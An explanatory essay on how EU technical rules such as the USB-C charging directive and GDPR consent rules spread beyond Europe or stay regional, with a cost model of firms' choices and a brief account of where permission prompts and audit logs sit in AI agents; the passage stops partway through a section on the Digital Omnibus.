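# When regional technical rules for devices become worldwide defaults, and what that means for AI agents

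## How a regional rule becomes a worldwide default

Governments write technical rules for devices and software sold in their own territory. Some of these rules change a product worldwide, while others change it only in the region that made the rule. European Union (EU) rules have changed the iPhone in both ways. After the EU made USB-C the common charging port for phones, Apple switched the iPhone to USB-C and sold the new model worldwide. Another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, places duties on gatekeepers, the large platform companies that the European Commission designates under it. To meet one of those duties, Apple added a screen, only in the EU, where users pick their default browser. According to Apple's *About the browser choice screen in the EU*, the screen appears when a user in the EU first opens Safari, Apple's own browser.

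Both rules act on a default, the setting or design that a user gets without choosing anything. De facto spread happens when a firm applies a region's rule to its product elsewhere, although no law there requires it. The USB-C port on the Chicago phone is an example. De jure spread happens when other governments adopt a similar rule in their own law. When the rule comes from the EU, both kinds are called the "Brussels effect", a term coined by the legal scholar Anu Bradford. Bradford (2012) argued in *The Brussels Effect* that EU rules take hold abroad without treaties or the cooperation of other governments.

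De facto spread can lead to de jure spread. Bradford (2014) explains why in *Exporting Standards*, a shorter version of the 2012 article. An exporter that has paid to meet the EU's rule competes at home with firms that never export and still sell to the laxer standard. The exporter would gain if its own government adopted the EU's rule, so it lobbies for that. How often this happens is less clear. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, found the route common for US and Californian rules, but found it demonstrated for only one EU rule, an environmental management scheme. Governments also copy EU law because it offers a ready text, because the EU promotes it in international bodies, or because trade with the EU depends on it. More than a dozen countries used the EU's 1985 directive on product liability as a ready text.

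### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford lists five conditions that a government must meet before its rule changes products worldwide:

- Market size: the more of its sales a firm makes in the region, the more it loses by leaving.
- Regulatory capacity: firms comply only if the regulator has the expertise to write a workable rule and the power to shut out those who break it.
- Strict rules: a firm that meets the strictest rule usually meets the laxer ones as well, so the strictest is the one worth building to.
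- Inelastic targets: whatever the rule regulates must be unable to move away. Consumers stay in Europe, while capital can leave.
- Non-divisibility: making a separate version for one region must cost more than applying its rule everywhere, or the firm will comply in that region and nowhere else.

How much a region's market influences a firm depends on how much the firm sells there. An EU directive on scrapped cars, which covers recyclable parts and toxic heavy metals, had almost no effect on US carmakers because they sold virtually no cars in Europe. Korean and Japanese carmakers, which had large European sales, did adjust. When two governments are each stricter on a different point, a firm that cannot sell different versions in different markets may build to a standard tougher than either government's.

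A rule that meets every condition except non-divisibility can still change nothing abroad, because firms can comply only in the region. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) said non-divisibility is the most analytically useful condition in the theory because it explains why companies sometimes follow one rule globally and sometimes take advantage of looser regimes.

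She distinguishes legal, technical and economic reasons why a firm cannot follow different rules in different markets. A merger is the clearest legal case, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. When the EU prohibited General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal ended worldwide, although the US authorities had already cleared it. Her main technical case is Google, which had trouble isolating the data it collected in Europe and so adjusted its operations globally to EU privacy standards. The economic reason is scale. Dow Chemical announced that all its production would meet the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever it sold the goods, because two production lines cost more than one.

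With genetically modified crops, the reasons for following one region's rule everywhere are partly technical and partly economic. A US farmer can grow one variety for Europe and another for home, but must then keep pollen from drifting between fields and use separate equipment, storage and shipping containers all the way to the buyer. Some farmers gave up on separation and grew only the varieties that the EU had approved.

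Other products and policies are easy to vary by region. DVDs carry region codes, which let film distributors set different prices and release dates in different regions. Carmakers fit different emissions technology for different markets. An employer can give its European staff the holidays that European law requires without giving them to staff elsewhere.

Technical obstacles to dividing markets can also weaken over time. Bradford notes that a firm that cannot separate its markets has an incentive to develop technology that can. This seems to have happened on part of the web since she wrote. *Global Web, Local Privacy? (2026)*, a measurement of web tracking, found many global sites showing cookie banners mainly to visitors from EU countries. Some firms that could divide their markets choose not to. Bradford mentions that a firm may want a uniform global brand, and may find it awkward to signal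 to some customers that it looks after them less well than it looks after Europeans.

### One version or two

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, two AI policy researchers, broke non-divisibility down into separate costs to study whether the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, would change AI products outside Europe. In their account, a firm facing a new EU rule decides whether to stay in the EU market. If it stays, it also decides whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere or make a second, non-compliant one. The rule spreads de facto only if the firm stays and sells the compliant product outside the EU too.

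A firm that sells the EU-compliant product everywhere loses revenue if customers outside the EU prefer a non-compliant version, and it pays any compliance cost that rises with the number of users. Software costs little to copy, but compliance can be labour-intensive. Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, according to one 2021 report, and Siegmann and Anderljung expect such numbers to grow almost in proportion to the customer base until machines can do the work. A rule that requires human reviewers therefore costs more with each country where the firm applies it. The one-off cost of meeting the EU rule doesn't affect the decision to extend compliance elsewhere, because the firm has already paid it to stay in the EU.

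Making two versions brings other costs, the largest of which is usually duplication. The amount of duplication depends on how early in production the versions split. Siegmann and Anderljung call this split forking. A rule about training data forces an early fork. The company may have to collect new data, train a second model and maintain both, and it loses some of the economies of scale that make AI profitable. A rule about what the user sees allows a late fork. For example, a company can use internet addresses to identify users in the EU and add a line of text telling them that they are talking to a chatbot. Tesla forked late when the EU revised its rules on driver assistance, using a software update to cut back Autopilot's functions in Europe while leaving its cars elsewhere unchanged.

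A regional build is a version of a product, or a switch inside it, that applies a region's rule only to users in that region. It works only if the firm can tell which users are there. Checking an internet address or asking the customer is cheap. The cost rises if the penalty for mistaking an EU user for someone else is heavy, because the firm then pays for more accurate checks. Siegmann and Anderljung expected these costs to be low in most cases.

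A firm that already runs separate versions for different markets is also likely to keep doing so, because it has paid much of the cost of separating them. Sometimes the law has pushed it to separate, as in China, India and Indonesia, which require firms to store or process data about their residents inside the country. A firm that has split its data systems to comply can more cheaply limit its response to the next rule to the markets where that rule applies.

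Siegmann and Anderljung hypothesised in 2022 that much of the Digital Markets Act would have no strong de facto effect, because firms could cheaply behave differently in different places and the conduct the Act forbids is profitable. Apple's regional browser screen fits that forecast. They thought parts of the AI Act were more likely to have such an effect, but others doubt this, including Crum (2025) in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the AI Act's record-keeping requirement for high-risk systems was among the more likely to spread, while firms might meet others, such as human oversight, with a superficial change made only for the EU.

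### The choice as a cost comparison

Four amounts capture most of this reasoning. Let V be the profit that a firm makes by selling in the region and C the cost of complying with the region's rule. Let D be the cost of keeping a separate regional version. G is the profit that the firm loses elsewhere by shipping the required feature there as well, and it is negative if users elsewhere like the feature. The firm has three options:

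- One worldwide version costs C + G.
- Two versions, one of them a regional build, cost C + D.
- Withholding, which means keeping the product or feature out of the region to escape its rule, costs V.

Each cost is how much less profit the firm makes than it would with no rule. With no rule it would make V + W, where W is its profit in the rest of the world. It makes V + W − C − G with one worldwide version, V + W − C − D with two versions, and only W if it withholds. Subtracting each of these from V + W gives the three costs above, and the firm takes the cheapest option. The numbers in this table are invented.

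| Invented amounts | One worldwide version (C + G) | Two versions (C + D) | Withholding (V) | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = 100, C = 20, D = 15, G = 5 | 25 | 35 | 100 | One worldwide version |
| V = 100, C = 20, D = 15, G = 60 | 80 | 35 | 100 | Two versions |
| V = 100, C = 120, D = 15, G = 5 | 125 | 135 | 100 | Withholding |

The firm bears C whether it makes one version or two, so the choice between them depends only on whether D is larger than G, which is non-divisibility written as an inequality. With D at 15, the firm switches from one version to two when G passes 15. C does affect whether the firm stays at all. In the first row, the firm would leave once C passed 95. A more expensive rule therefore makes the firm more likely to leave, and it favours a worldwide version only if its demands also force an early fork and raise D.

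Small changes in D can change the firm's choice. If the firm in the first row already has a switch that turns features on by country, so that D is only 3, two versions cost 23 and one costs 25. The feature then stays regional even though users elsewhere barely mind it. If users elsewhere like the feature, G is negative and one version is cheaper, however little the switch costs. If they like it enough that the gain exceeds C, the firm has a reason to add the feature even without the rule, so the rule explains little of the feature's spread.

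V depends on what the firm would have to give up. Bradford thought that firms would rarely forgo the EU, which is plausible when that means abandoning all their European customers. But a firm can also withhold a single feature and keep selling the phone, and V is then only the profit from that feature. With V at 20 and everything else as in the first row, withholding is the cheapest option.

Bradford's other conditions fit into the same comparison. A large market makes V large, and inelastic targets keep V from moving elsewhere once the rule applies. Regulatory capacity matters because ignoring the rule, an option the table leaves out, would often be cheapest without a credible penalty. Strictness leaves room for spread, because a rule changes nothing in countries that already match it. With de jure spread, a second government adopts the rule, and the firm must ship the feature in that country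 too or leave it. V then covers two markets, G shrinks to the firm's losses in the remaining ones, and a worldwide version becomes more attractive.

The values in this comparison are hard to estimate because firms rarely publish D or G, and a firm that opposes a rule gains by overstating C. Outsiders can see which option the firm took, but they have to infer the amounts from the engineering, from how users react, and from what firms do under similar rules.

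### Where prompts and logs sit in an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions such as opening apps, sending messages or running code. Regional rules could cover two of its safety features, permission prompts and audit logs. A permission prompt is a request for the user's approval before the agent reads data or takes an action. An audit log is a stored record of what the agent did, when, with what data and on whose approval. Where each feature sits in the agent determines how early a firm would have to split its product into separate versions to change it.

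The model only produces output, such as text or a request to use a tool. The program around it, which engineers call the harness, carries out actions such as opening a calendar or sending an email. The harness also passes the model its instructions and can block or log its tool calls. Anthropic's glossary calls its coding agent, Claude Code, the harness and Claude the model inside it. *How Claude Code works*, the agent's documentation, describes the harness as the layer that provides the tools and manages what the model sees.

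The harness runs on top of the phone or computer's operating system, which controls access to files, the microphone and other apps. The harness also connects to other services. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion (2026)* lists what a harness can turn a model's output into, including browser actions, commands to the computer, and API calls (requests from one program to another). The company running the model, or a service on the other end of a connection, also keeps records on its own servers.

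Suppose a user asks an agent to move a dentist's appointment and tell a colleague. The model returns a request to open the calendar. The harness checks its permission model, which, in the terms of *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness (2026)*, sorts actions into those that run automatically, need approval or are prohibited. If the action needs approval, the harness shows a prompt and waits. Once the user agrees, the harness makes the change and returns the result to the model, which then requests the next step, messaging the colleague. If the harness has never had access to the user's contacts, the operating system may show its own prompt at that point.

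Permission prompts can come from the harness or the operating system, and a company can change either without retraining the model. A sandbox, by contrast, is a hard limit on what the agent's programs can reach. Permissions determine which actions within that limit the agent may take without asking, and either safeguard can fail while the other still works.

Logs are more scattered. Every tool call passes through the harness, so that is the obvious place to record them, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)* gives it the job of logging and tracing every step. But developers who build agents with Anthropic's software can also export traces and events to their own monitoring systems. The company that runs the model may keep a record of what the user and the model wrote. The dentist's booking service may record when the appointment moved, but that record would not show whether the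 user had approved the change.

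## The USB-C charging port

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, spent more than a decade trying to get a common phone charger without a law. In March 2009 it told phone makers to adopt one voluntarily or face legislation, according to the news site EUbusiness, and 14 manufacturers signed an agreement that June. They accounted for about 90% of the phones sold in the EU, according to an Irish parliamentary record (Oireachtas, 2013). The agreement let manufacturers comply by offering an adaptor, so Apple, which had signed, was free to introduce its own Lightning connector in 2012.

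The voluntary approach had some effect. The number of charger types fell from more than 30 to three by 2022, according to an article in The Conversation. One of the three was Lightning, which Apple fought to keep. *Goodbye, lightning charger. Hello, USB-C* (Walt, 2022) reported that Apple spent millions lobbying EU officials against a mandatory charger. Apple also released the iPhone 14 with a Lightning port weeks before the European Parliament passed the law by 602 votes to 13.

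That law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2380* (2022), covers 13 kinds of device that can charge by cable. Its requirements began to apply to phones, tablets, headphones and most of the others on 28 December 2024, and to laptops on 28 April 2026. The iPhone 15 went on sale on 22 September 2023, 15 months before the deadline for phones, with a USB-C port in every market. *Get ready to replace all your iPhone charging cables* (Jones, 2023) quotes Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, conceding a year before the launch: "Obviously we'll have to comply."

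Apple could have complied without changing the iPhone worldwide. The European Commission's *Guidance for the interpretation of the Common Charger Directive* (2024) explains that the rules apply only in the EU and that manufacturers may fit other ports elsewhere. Even in the EU, Apple could have sold a phone with both Lightning and USB-C ports, or one that charged only wirelessly, but it could no longer rely on an adaptor.

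### Five requirements, unevenly spread

The port is the best known of the directive's five requirements:

- Port: a covered device must have a USB-C socket that works at all times.
- Fast charging: a device that charges at more than 15 watts must support USB Power Delivery (USB PD), a protocol through which device and charger settle how much power to send.
- Label: the box and the instructions must give the minimum and maximum wattage that a charger should supply.
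- Sale without a charger: a seller who offers the device with a charger must also offer it without one.
- Pictogram: a symbol on the box, and next to the price online, must show whether there is a charger inside.

Apple switched the iPhone to USB-C worldwide, but the directive required little change to Apple's laptops. The 2026 MacBook Air charges through either of its two USB-C ports and also has MagSafe, Apple's own magnetic connector, which the directive allows as an extra.

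Fast charging through USB PD is also the same across regions. Apple's US specification page, *MacBook Air (13-inch, M5)*, and the South African edition of its *MacBook Air Technical Specifications* both list it. The EU had little to do with this, because USB PD was an international standard before the directive required it.

Apple stopped including chargers with iPhones when it launched the iPhone 12 in 2020, citing environmental reasons, according to heise online's *MacBook Pro 2025*. The directive didn't exist yet, so it can't explain that change.

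Laptops are a better test. In October 2025 Apple left the charger out of its new MacBook Pro in Europe but kept it in the US. An Apple spokesperson attributed the change to the coming EU rule, according to MacRumors' *New MacBook Pro Does Not Include a Charger in the Box* (2025). The rule only required Apple to offer a version without a charger, but selling only that version also complies and saves stocking two boxes for every laptop. The legal reason isn't entirely clear, since 9to5Mac attributed the missing charger to rules on electronic waste. Apple also left the charger out in the UK, which is no longer in the EU.

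By March 2026 none of Apple's new MacBooks came with a charger in the EU or the UK. MacRumors' *Apple Does Not Include a Charger With All New MacBooks* (2026) reports that buyers in all other countries still get one, but Apple's specifications for South Africa and Botswana list the adapter as sold separately, as they do for the UK. Buyers in the US, Singapore and Kuwait get a 40-watt adapter in the box. Apple may supply southern Africa with the same boxes as Europe, which would be a modest case of de facto spread.

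Apple can vary what's in the box cheaply because its laptops already differ by country, with one of two keyboard layouts and a local plug on the adapter. Leaving the charger out also saves Apple money, but it doesn't always pass the saving on to buyers. iDownloadBlog's *No charger in the box with the new M5 MacBook Pro* reports that the starting price fell by €100 in France, where the adapter costs €65, but stayed at £1,599 in the UK, where it costs £59. It's less clear why Apple still includes a charger in the US, since it stopped including one with iPhones there years ago. Perhaps fewer Americans have a spare charger powerful enough for a laptop.

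The label and the pictogram seem to have stayed mostly in Europe. Apple's MacBook Air leaflet for the EU and UK carries the directive's wording, with a minimum of 30 watts and a maximum of 72, and its iPhone 17 Pro Max leaflet ties the same wording to one model number. Some of the information has spread along with the charger-free box. The South African specifications give the 30-watt minimum, which buyers there need to choose their own charger, while the US page omits it. Firms can add the label and pictogram as stickers, so putting them only on boxes bound for the EU costs very little.

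### Why Apple did not keep Lightning for other markets

A port is much harder to vary than a sticker. A Lightning version of the iPhone 15 would have needed its own frame opening, connector and charging circuitry, and therefore extra tooling and testing. Apple would have had to forecast demand for each version separately. A phone that comes in five colours and three storage sizes has 15 versions, and offering a second type of port makes 30. Owners would also have needed different cables and docks. The Conversation's article predicted this kind of economic non-divisibility in 2022, before the switch, but did not estimate the cost.

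Apple's range weakens part of this explanation, because iPhones already have regional hardware variants. Since the iPhone 14, US models have had no tray for a physical SIM card, while models in most other countries have kept one. Radio hardware can differ too, and Apple identifies the variants by model number. The UK iPhone 17, for example, is the A3520 and has its own list of radio bands. The US phone already had a different frame and its own model number, so Apple could have kept Lightning there without adding another version to its stock. It would probably have put that phone through separate radio tests anyway.

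The costs of tooling and accessories explain the worldwide switch better. Unlike removing a SIM tray, changing the port affects every product that plugs into the phone. The directive also covers earbuds, headphones, keyboards and mice, and Espósito notes in *iPhone 14 and iPhone SE no longer available in most EU countries* that Apple has moved AirPods and the Magic Mouse to USB-C. To keep Lightning for Americans, Apple would have had to make second versions of those products or sell Americans a Lightning phone with USB-C earbuds. With the same connector on both, an iPhone 15 can charge AirPods through a cable.

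At the end of 2024, Apple still sold three older Lightning phones as cheaper options: the iPhone 14, the iPhone 14 Plus and the third-generation iPhone SE. It withdrew them from its online stores in most EU countries and Switzerland rather than redesign them for the EU, and went on selling them in the UK. Shops could still sell stock that had arrived in the EU before the deadline, because the directive applies to each unit that enters the market, not to each model.

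The split lasted less than eight weeks. On 19 February 2025, the day it announced the iPhone 16e, Apple dropped the iPhone 14 and 14 Plus (MacRumors, *Apple Discontinues iPhone 14 and 14 Plus*, 2025) and the SE, which left no Lightning iPhone in its range (MacRumors, *Apple Discontinues iPhone SE*, 2025). Other retailers kept selling their remaining stock (heise online, *End of an era*).

The iPhone 14 was retired sooner than expected. In December 2024, Android Authority's *USB laws are forcing Apple to retire these iPhone models early* gave autumn 2025 as its usual retirement date and predicted that it would stay in US shops well into the year. Its early retirement fits the idea that an old model is hardly worth making once it has lost a large market. But Apple launched the 16e as a new cheaper model on the same day, and the SE was due for replacement anyway. Eight weeks is too short a period,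 and too affected by the launch, to show how long Apple would have accepted different ports in different regions. Apple did accept the difference when it only had to remove a phone from a regional website.

### Was Apple switching anyway?

Apple may already have been moving to USB-C, and might have switched the iPhone without the EU's rule. The iPad dropped Lightning before the iPhone did, and newer MacBooks already charged by USB-C. Apple had also helped found the USB standard. Android phones such as Google's Pixel 7 used the port too, and EU lawmakers justified choosing it partly on the grounds that it was already used worldwide.

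Apple's conduct before the vote is evidence against the view that it would have switched the iPhone to USB-C without the law. If Apple had been planning to change the port anyway, it would have had little reason to spend millions opposing the rule, or to commission a study that put the possible loss to consumers from blocked innovation in the billions. Apple also had a financial reason to keep Lightning, because it controlled the connector and sold the cables for $19 to $29 each. The timing suggests that the law prompted the change. Apple usually keeps older iPhones on sale as cheaper options, so a model launched in September 2023 needed USB-C if Apple wanted to keep selling it in the EU after December 2024.

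The directive probably explains when the iPhone switched to USB-C, but Apple's earlier switch of iPads and MacBooks better explains why the change was worldwide. Customers with a recent iPad or MacBook could now use the same cable for their iPhone, and Apple could advertise transfers of 10 gigabits per second on the iPhone 15 Pro. Apple therefore probably lost little profit by shipping USB-C outside the EU (G in the cost comparison), so a single design could be cheaper even if a second one would have added only a modest cost.

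Apple and the Commission still disagree about whether the rule slows innovation. Apple argued that a compulsory port would hold back better ones. The Commission replies that firms may add their own ports and charging protocols, and that it can update the technical standards. In 2023 it did so, raising the power that the common charging system must support from 100 to 240 watts. These points don't fully answer the objection, because a firm with a better connector would still have to include USB-C, and a phone has little room for two ports. If Apple is right, the rule also holds back better ports for buyers outside the EU.

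### Products outside the rule

If USB-C was spreading without the law, it should also appear on devices that the law leaves out. The European Commission's *market developments, market fragmentation and technological progress of wired charging* (2026), a report published that June, gives counts from a study of products in 2023:

| Product | Devices examined | With a USB-C port |
|---|---|---|
| Game controllers | 23 | 18 |
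| Drones | 17 | 11 |
| Virtual and augmented reality headsets | 20 | 8 |
| Wearables, mostly smartwatches and similar | 63 | 4 |
| Electric toothbrushes | 15 | 1 |
| Remote-controlled toys | 31 | 0 |

Most of the controllers and drones had the port although no EU rule required it, which supports the view that the market was adopting USB-C by itself. The low counts have mostly practical causes. A smartwatch has little room for a socket, so it usually charges on a pad. Toothbrush makers found that USB-C sockets failed their tests because the pins sit close together and water can short them. Toys have their own safety standards, which require a charger in the box.

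The Commission expects that more of these products have adopted USB-C since 2023, as a spillover from the directive. That is plausible, because a firm that buys USB-C parts for its phones can use them in its headsets too. But the counts come from a single year, after the directive had passed and before it applied, so they can't separate the law's influence from an existing trend.

A matching socket doesn't guarantee that a charger will work. More than 60% of device owners in the study had trouble at least once when using a charger other than the one supplied, which the Commission blames on products that don't fully follow the USB specifications. Only one of the 23 controllers supported USB PD, though most devices of this kind draw too little power to need it.

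The Commission favours extending the requirements to headsets, personal drones, game controllers and wearables, because relying on spillover would leave adoption to the goodwill of manufacturers. It would leave out toothbrushes and remote-controlled toys. From 14 December 2028, a separate EU regulation will require each charger for radio equipment to have at least one USB-C port.

Other countries have since written the requirement into their own laws. Saudi Arabia began to require USB-C on phones in January 2025, and South Korea did so that February. The Commission has said that the EU's rules may come to apply in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway through their agreement with the EU. The Saudi and Korean rules changed little at Apple, which had by then sold the iPhone 15 with USB-C worldwide for more than a year. They matter more for manufacturers that sell little in Europe and had no other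 reason to switch.

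## GDPR consent banners

A website can vary a cookie banner far more easily than Apple can vary a charging port, because it can choose which version to show each time someone loads a page. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in the visitor's browser. Some cookies keep the visitor logged in, while others let advertising companies recognise the same person across many sites. Cookie banners exist mainly because of two EU laws.

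### What the two laws require

Since a 2009 amendment, the 2002 ePrivacy Directive has required sites to get consent before storing information on a visitor's device or reading information already there. It exempts whatever a site strictly needs to provide a service the visitor has asked for, such as a login.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018 and sets the standard for consent. Consent must be a clear affirmative act, and must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous (van Eijk, Asghari and colleagues, *The Impact of User Location on Cookie Notices*, 2021). The GDPR also covers how the data is used afterwards. A data broker that profiles people's browsing needs consent under the ePrivacy Directive to place its cookies, and then a legal basis under the GDPR to process the data they collect.

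Neither law describes a banner in detail, so court rulings and fines have shaped the design. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compares its results with those of earlier studies. About half of the banners studied in 2019 had boxes already ticked. The EU's highest court ruled against that design, and by 2022 only 1.9% of banners used it. In December 2021 the French regulator fined Google and Meta for making cookies easier to accept than to refuse. Between 2021 and 2022, the share of banners on a set of German sites that had accept and reject buttons on the first page rose from 15% to 48%.

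The GDPR applies to a site in the EU wherever its visitors are, and to a site elsewhere when it handles the data of visitors in the EU. A French site that shows its banner to a New Yorker is therefore obeying the law, while a US site that does the same may be an example of de facto spread.

### How a site chooses a banner

A browser sends its IP address with every page request so that the site can reply. The site can look up that address in a database that links addresses to countries. It shows a visitor in Paris the banner and holds back the advertising scripts until the visitor accepts them, but it can load the scripts straight away for a visitor in Ohio, with or without a banner.

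Some sites write their own consent banners. Others use a ready-made banner from a consent-management provider, which records the visitor's choice and lets advertisers' scripts read it through a standard function. *Exploring the Cookieverse* (Rasaii, Singh and colleagues, 2023) found that about half of the 1,000 most popular sites showed a banner, and about 13% used such a provider. Four companies, OneTrust, Quantcast, Sourcepoint and Google, supplied more than half of the ready-made banners. None of the top 46 sites used a provider, perhaps because large internet companies avoid trusting outsiders with privacy-sensitive data.

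Choosing a version by the visitor's country is a late fork, so a separate European version costs little (D in the cost comparison). The loss from asking every visitor for consent before tracking (G) depends on how much the site earns from tracking. Suppose a site gets a million visits a month from outside the EU, and earns $10 per thousand visits with tracked advertising and $5 without. If 30% of those visitors refused tracking, the site would lose $1,500 a month. These amounts are invented, but a site that depends on advertising could easily lose more than a country setting costs. A banner that lets tracking start before the visitor consents costs the site much less, so banners should spread further than the practice of waiting for consent.

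### Where banners appear

Researchers test this by visiting the same sites from different countries. *RegTrack* (Prasad, Vora and colleagues, 2026) loaded 743 popular sites from servers in Frankfurt, Paris, Dublin, Ohio, California, Quebec, Mumbai and Singapore. It loaded each site ten times with each of four browsers from each location, both without touching the banner and after accepting everything. Banners appeared on 60% to 61% of the sites when loaded from the three EU cities.

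The 118 sites with servers in the US give the clearest comparison between regions. Between 61% and 64% of them showed a banner to visitors in the EU, compared with 27% for visitors in Ohio, 31% in California, 33% in both Mumbai and Singapore, and 40% in Quebec.

In December 2024, Grossman and colleagues visited 2,579 sites from both Paris and New York, took screenshots, and sorted the banners by hand into 17 types. They counted a site as European if its address ended in .eu or the country code of an EU member or the UK. Of the 1,003 European sites they could reach from both cities, 139 showed Americans a different banner or none. Of these, 115 removed the banner and 14 replaced a compliant banner with a less compliant one. The GDPR still applies to these sites when an American visits, so some of them may be breaking it.

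| Sites | Banner shown to EU visitors | Banner shown to visitors elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 popular sites, 2022 (Rasaii and colleagues) | about 47% | under 30% |
| European sites, 2024 (Grossman and colleagues) | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Non-European sites, 2024 (Grossman and colleagues) | 37.9% | 18.8% |
| Sites with servers in the US (Prasad and colleagues) | 61–64% | 27–40% |
| Sites with servers in the EU (Prasad and colleagues) | 60–62% | 42–44% |

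The row for non-European sites is the best guide to de facto spread, because the GDPR doesn't require those sites to show Americans anything. About half as many of them showed a banner to a visitor in New York as to one in Paris. The 18.8% for New York probably overstates the EU's influence, because some of these banners respond to California's privacy law by letting visitors opt out of the sale of their data. The banners that these sites showed in New York were also weaker, with 13.5% fully meeting EU guidance, compared with 48.4% of those shown in Paris.

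Consent banners shown to American visitors have become more likely to offer a way to refuse. Grossman and colleagues found that 66.1% of the banners that non-European sites showed in New York offered one. An earlier study found that about 25% did in 2019, although it sampled different sites.

It's harder to tell whether sites have become more likely to treat visitors differently by location. Van Eijk and colleagues visited about 1,500 sites from 18 countries in January 2019 and found that the visitor's location mattered only for .com sites. On those, being in the EU roughly doubled the odds of seeing a banner. Sites with national addresses, such as .fr or .nl, showed much the same notice to everyone. The researchers suggest that sites follow the rules of their main audience. A .com site often has audiences in many countries, so it has more reason to distinguish between them.

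But European sites were already treating visitors differently in another crawl from 2018 and 2019, which Grossman and colleagues include in their comparison. By the end of that crawl, about 80% of the European sites showed a banner to EU visitors and about 60% showed one to Americans. The two crawls used different sites and different methods of detecting banners, so we can't infer a trend from them.

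In early 2022, Rasaii and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites from eight cities on six continents. They also found banners mostly in Europe, using software that recognised them with about 99% accuracy.

### Tracking before the click

Waiting for consent matters more for privacy than showing a banner. Prasad and colleagues counted the third-party advertising and tracking domains that each site contacted. Where a banner appeared in France, sites contacted an average of 9.3 of these domains before any click and 33.9 after the software accepted everything. In Ohio the averages were 48.5 and 56.2, so sites contacted more of these domains before any click in Ohio than after full acceptance in France.

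Sites without a banner contacted 8 to 10 tracking domains when visited from the EU and 37 to 58 when visited from elsewhere. Part of that gap arises because a site can show its banner only to EU visitors and load its trackers immediately for Americans. Such a site counts as having no banner only when visited from the US.

The law probably doesn't explain all of these differences. Prasad and colleagues note that advertising markets also vary by region, and that their lists of tracking domains can cause some harmless requests to be counted as tracking. But the measured gap is large, and Rasaii and colleagues found a similar one with a different measure. Before any click, 30% of sites in their crawl set tracking cookies for EU visitors, compared with 43% for visitors elsewhere. The New York Times site set about 5 third-party cookies in Germany and Sweden, 10 in Brazil and more than 80 in the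 other countries. The 30% figure also means that many sites ignored the consent rule inside the EU.

A few sites seem to treat visitors alike wherever they are. Rasaii and colleagues could accept a banner from all eight cities on about 18% of the 10,000 sites, and 21% of those, or about 4% of the full list, then set the same number of third-party cookies in every city. Some banners spread beyond the EU, but the practice of waiting for consent before tracking mostly did not.

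### Rights over stored data

The GDPR also gives people rights over data that a company already holds, including the rights to see, correct and delete it. In 2018 Microsoft extended the regulation's core rights to all its consumer customers worldwide. A company that keeps everyone's account data in similar systems can give all its users the same pages for viewing and deleting data, so limiting those pages to Europeans would probably save it little. Microsoft also earns most of its money from software and cloud services, so it loses less than an advertising company when users delete their data.

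Facebook went in the other direction the same year. Its users outside the US and Canada had agreed to terms with its Irish subsidiary, and it moved about 1.5 billion of them, in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America, to terms with its US parent. The GDPR covers a company in the EU even when its users live elsewhere, so the Irish terms might have given those users a claim to GDPR protection. Facebook could change the terms without changing its software, and terms are easy to vary by country. A firm can therefore keep one set of privacy tools for everyone and still limit who can enforce the law against it.

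The legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter studied the privacy policies of US online services and found that many of them set separate terms for Europeans. In practice, though, a company may treat European and other users more similarly or less similarly than its policy states. Microsoft and Facebook may also have had motives that outsiders can't see. Still, these cases together suggest that GDPR rights spread when a firm gains little from denying them to other users, and that legal liability under the GDPR is easier to confine to Europe than the tools firms build to comply with it.

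### Privacy laws outside the EU

Other governments have adopted laws like the GDPR more readily than websites have adopted its consent rule. Brazil's data protection law, which took effect in September 2020, closely resembles the GDPR and requires consent before a site stores personal data. Prasad and colleagues describe China's personal information law as requiring similar consent. The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU. California's law, passed in June 2018, lets residents see their data and refuse its sale but doesn't require sites to ask before tracking them.

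The EU gives other governments a reason to adopt similar rules. Companies can send personal data freely from the EU to countries whose data protection the European Commission has judged adequate. These include Argentina, Japan, South Korea and Uruguay.

Similar privacy laws can have different effects on websites. Rasaii and colleagues found no measurable effect of the Brazilian or Californian laws on tracking cookies, and their software found the most banners in the EU. The Brazilian law had been in force for about 16 months at the time of their crawl. Weaker enforcement may explain the Brazilian result, since European banners changed most after rulings and fines. The Californian result is less surprising, because an opt-out law lets sites track visitors who have clicked nothing. Sites that publicly stated that they complied with the Californian law set more tracking cookies than others,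 perhaps because sites that sell the most data have the most reason to post a notice.

### Consent by habit

Even where a site waits for a click, the click may reveal little about what the visitor wants. Prasad and colleagues cite a user study in which 72% of participants accepted all cookies. *The Internet with Privacy Policies* (Jha, Trevisan and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research showing that most people ignore privacy notices and tend to accept when a large banner offers a default button. After Jha and colleagues' software accepted a banner, some sites loaded as many as 70 trackers, and pages with many trackers and adverts took two to three times as long to load.

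Banner design accounts for some of this. Grossman and colleagues used a computer-vision model to estimate how strongly each button drew the eye on 894 banners that met EU guidance. On 38% of the banners, the accept button stood out by at least 7% more than the alternatives. Colour was the most familiar method, but size and position also mattered, and a site could show the reject option as a plain link. European sites were about 48% more likely than others to use such designs, which suggests that firms under strict rules look for whatever persuasion the rules still allow.

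These figures can't show whether people accept out of habit, because of the banner's design, or because they don't care. Grossman and colleagues point out that people in banner experiments may accept because years of banners with no real choice have taught them to. Participants may also trust researchers with their data more than they would trust a website. So 72% is not an estimate of how many people want tracking. Likewise, people who approve an AI agent's requests by habit may not want what they approve.

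### The plan for a browser signal

The Commission proposed a remedy in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several digital laws at once. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), Article 88a would move the consent rule for cookies that involve personal data from the ePrivacy Directive to the GDPR. Sites would have to let visitors refuse with one click and could not ask them again for six months. Sites would no longer need consent for cookies used for security or for counting their audience in aggregate.

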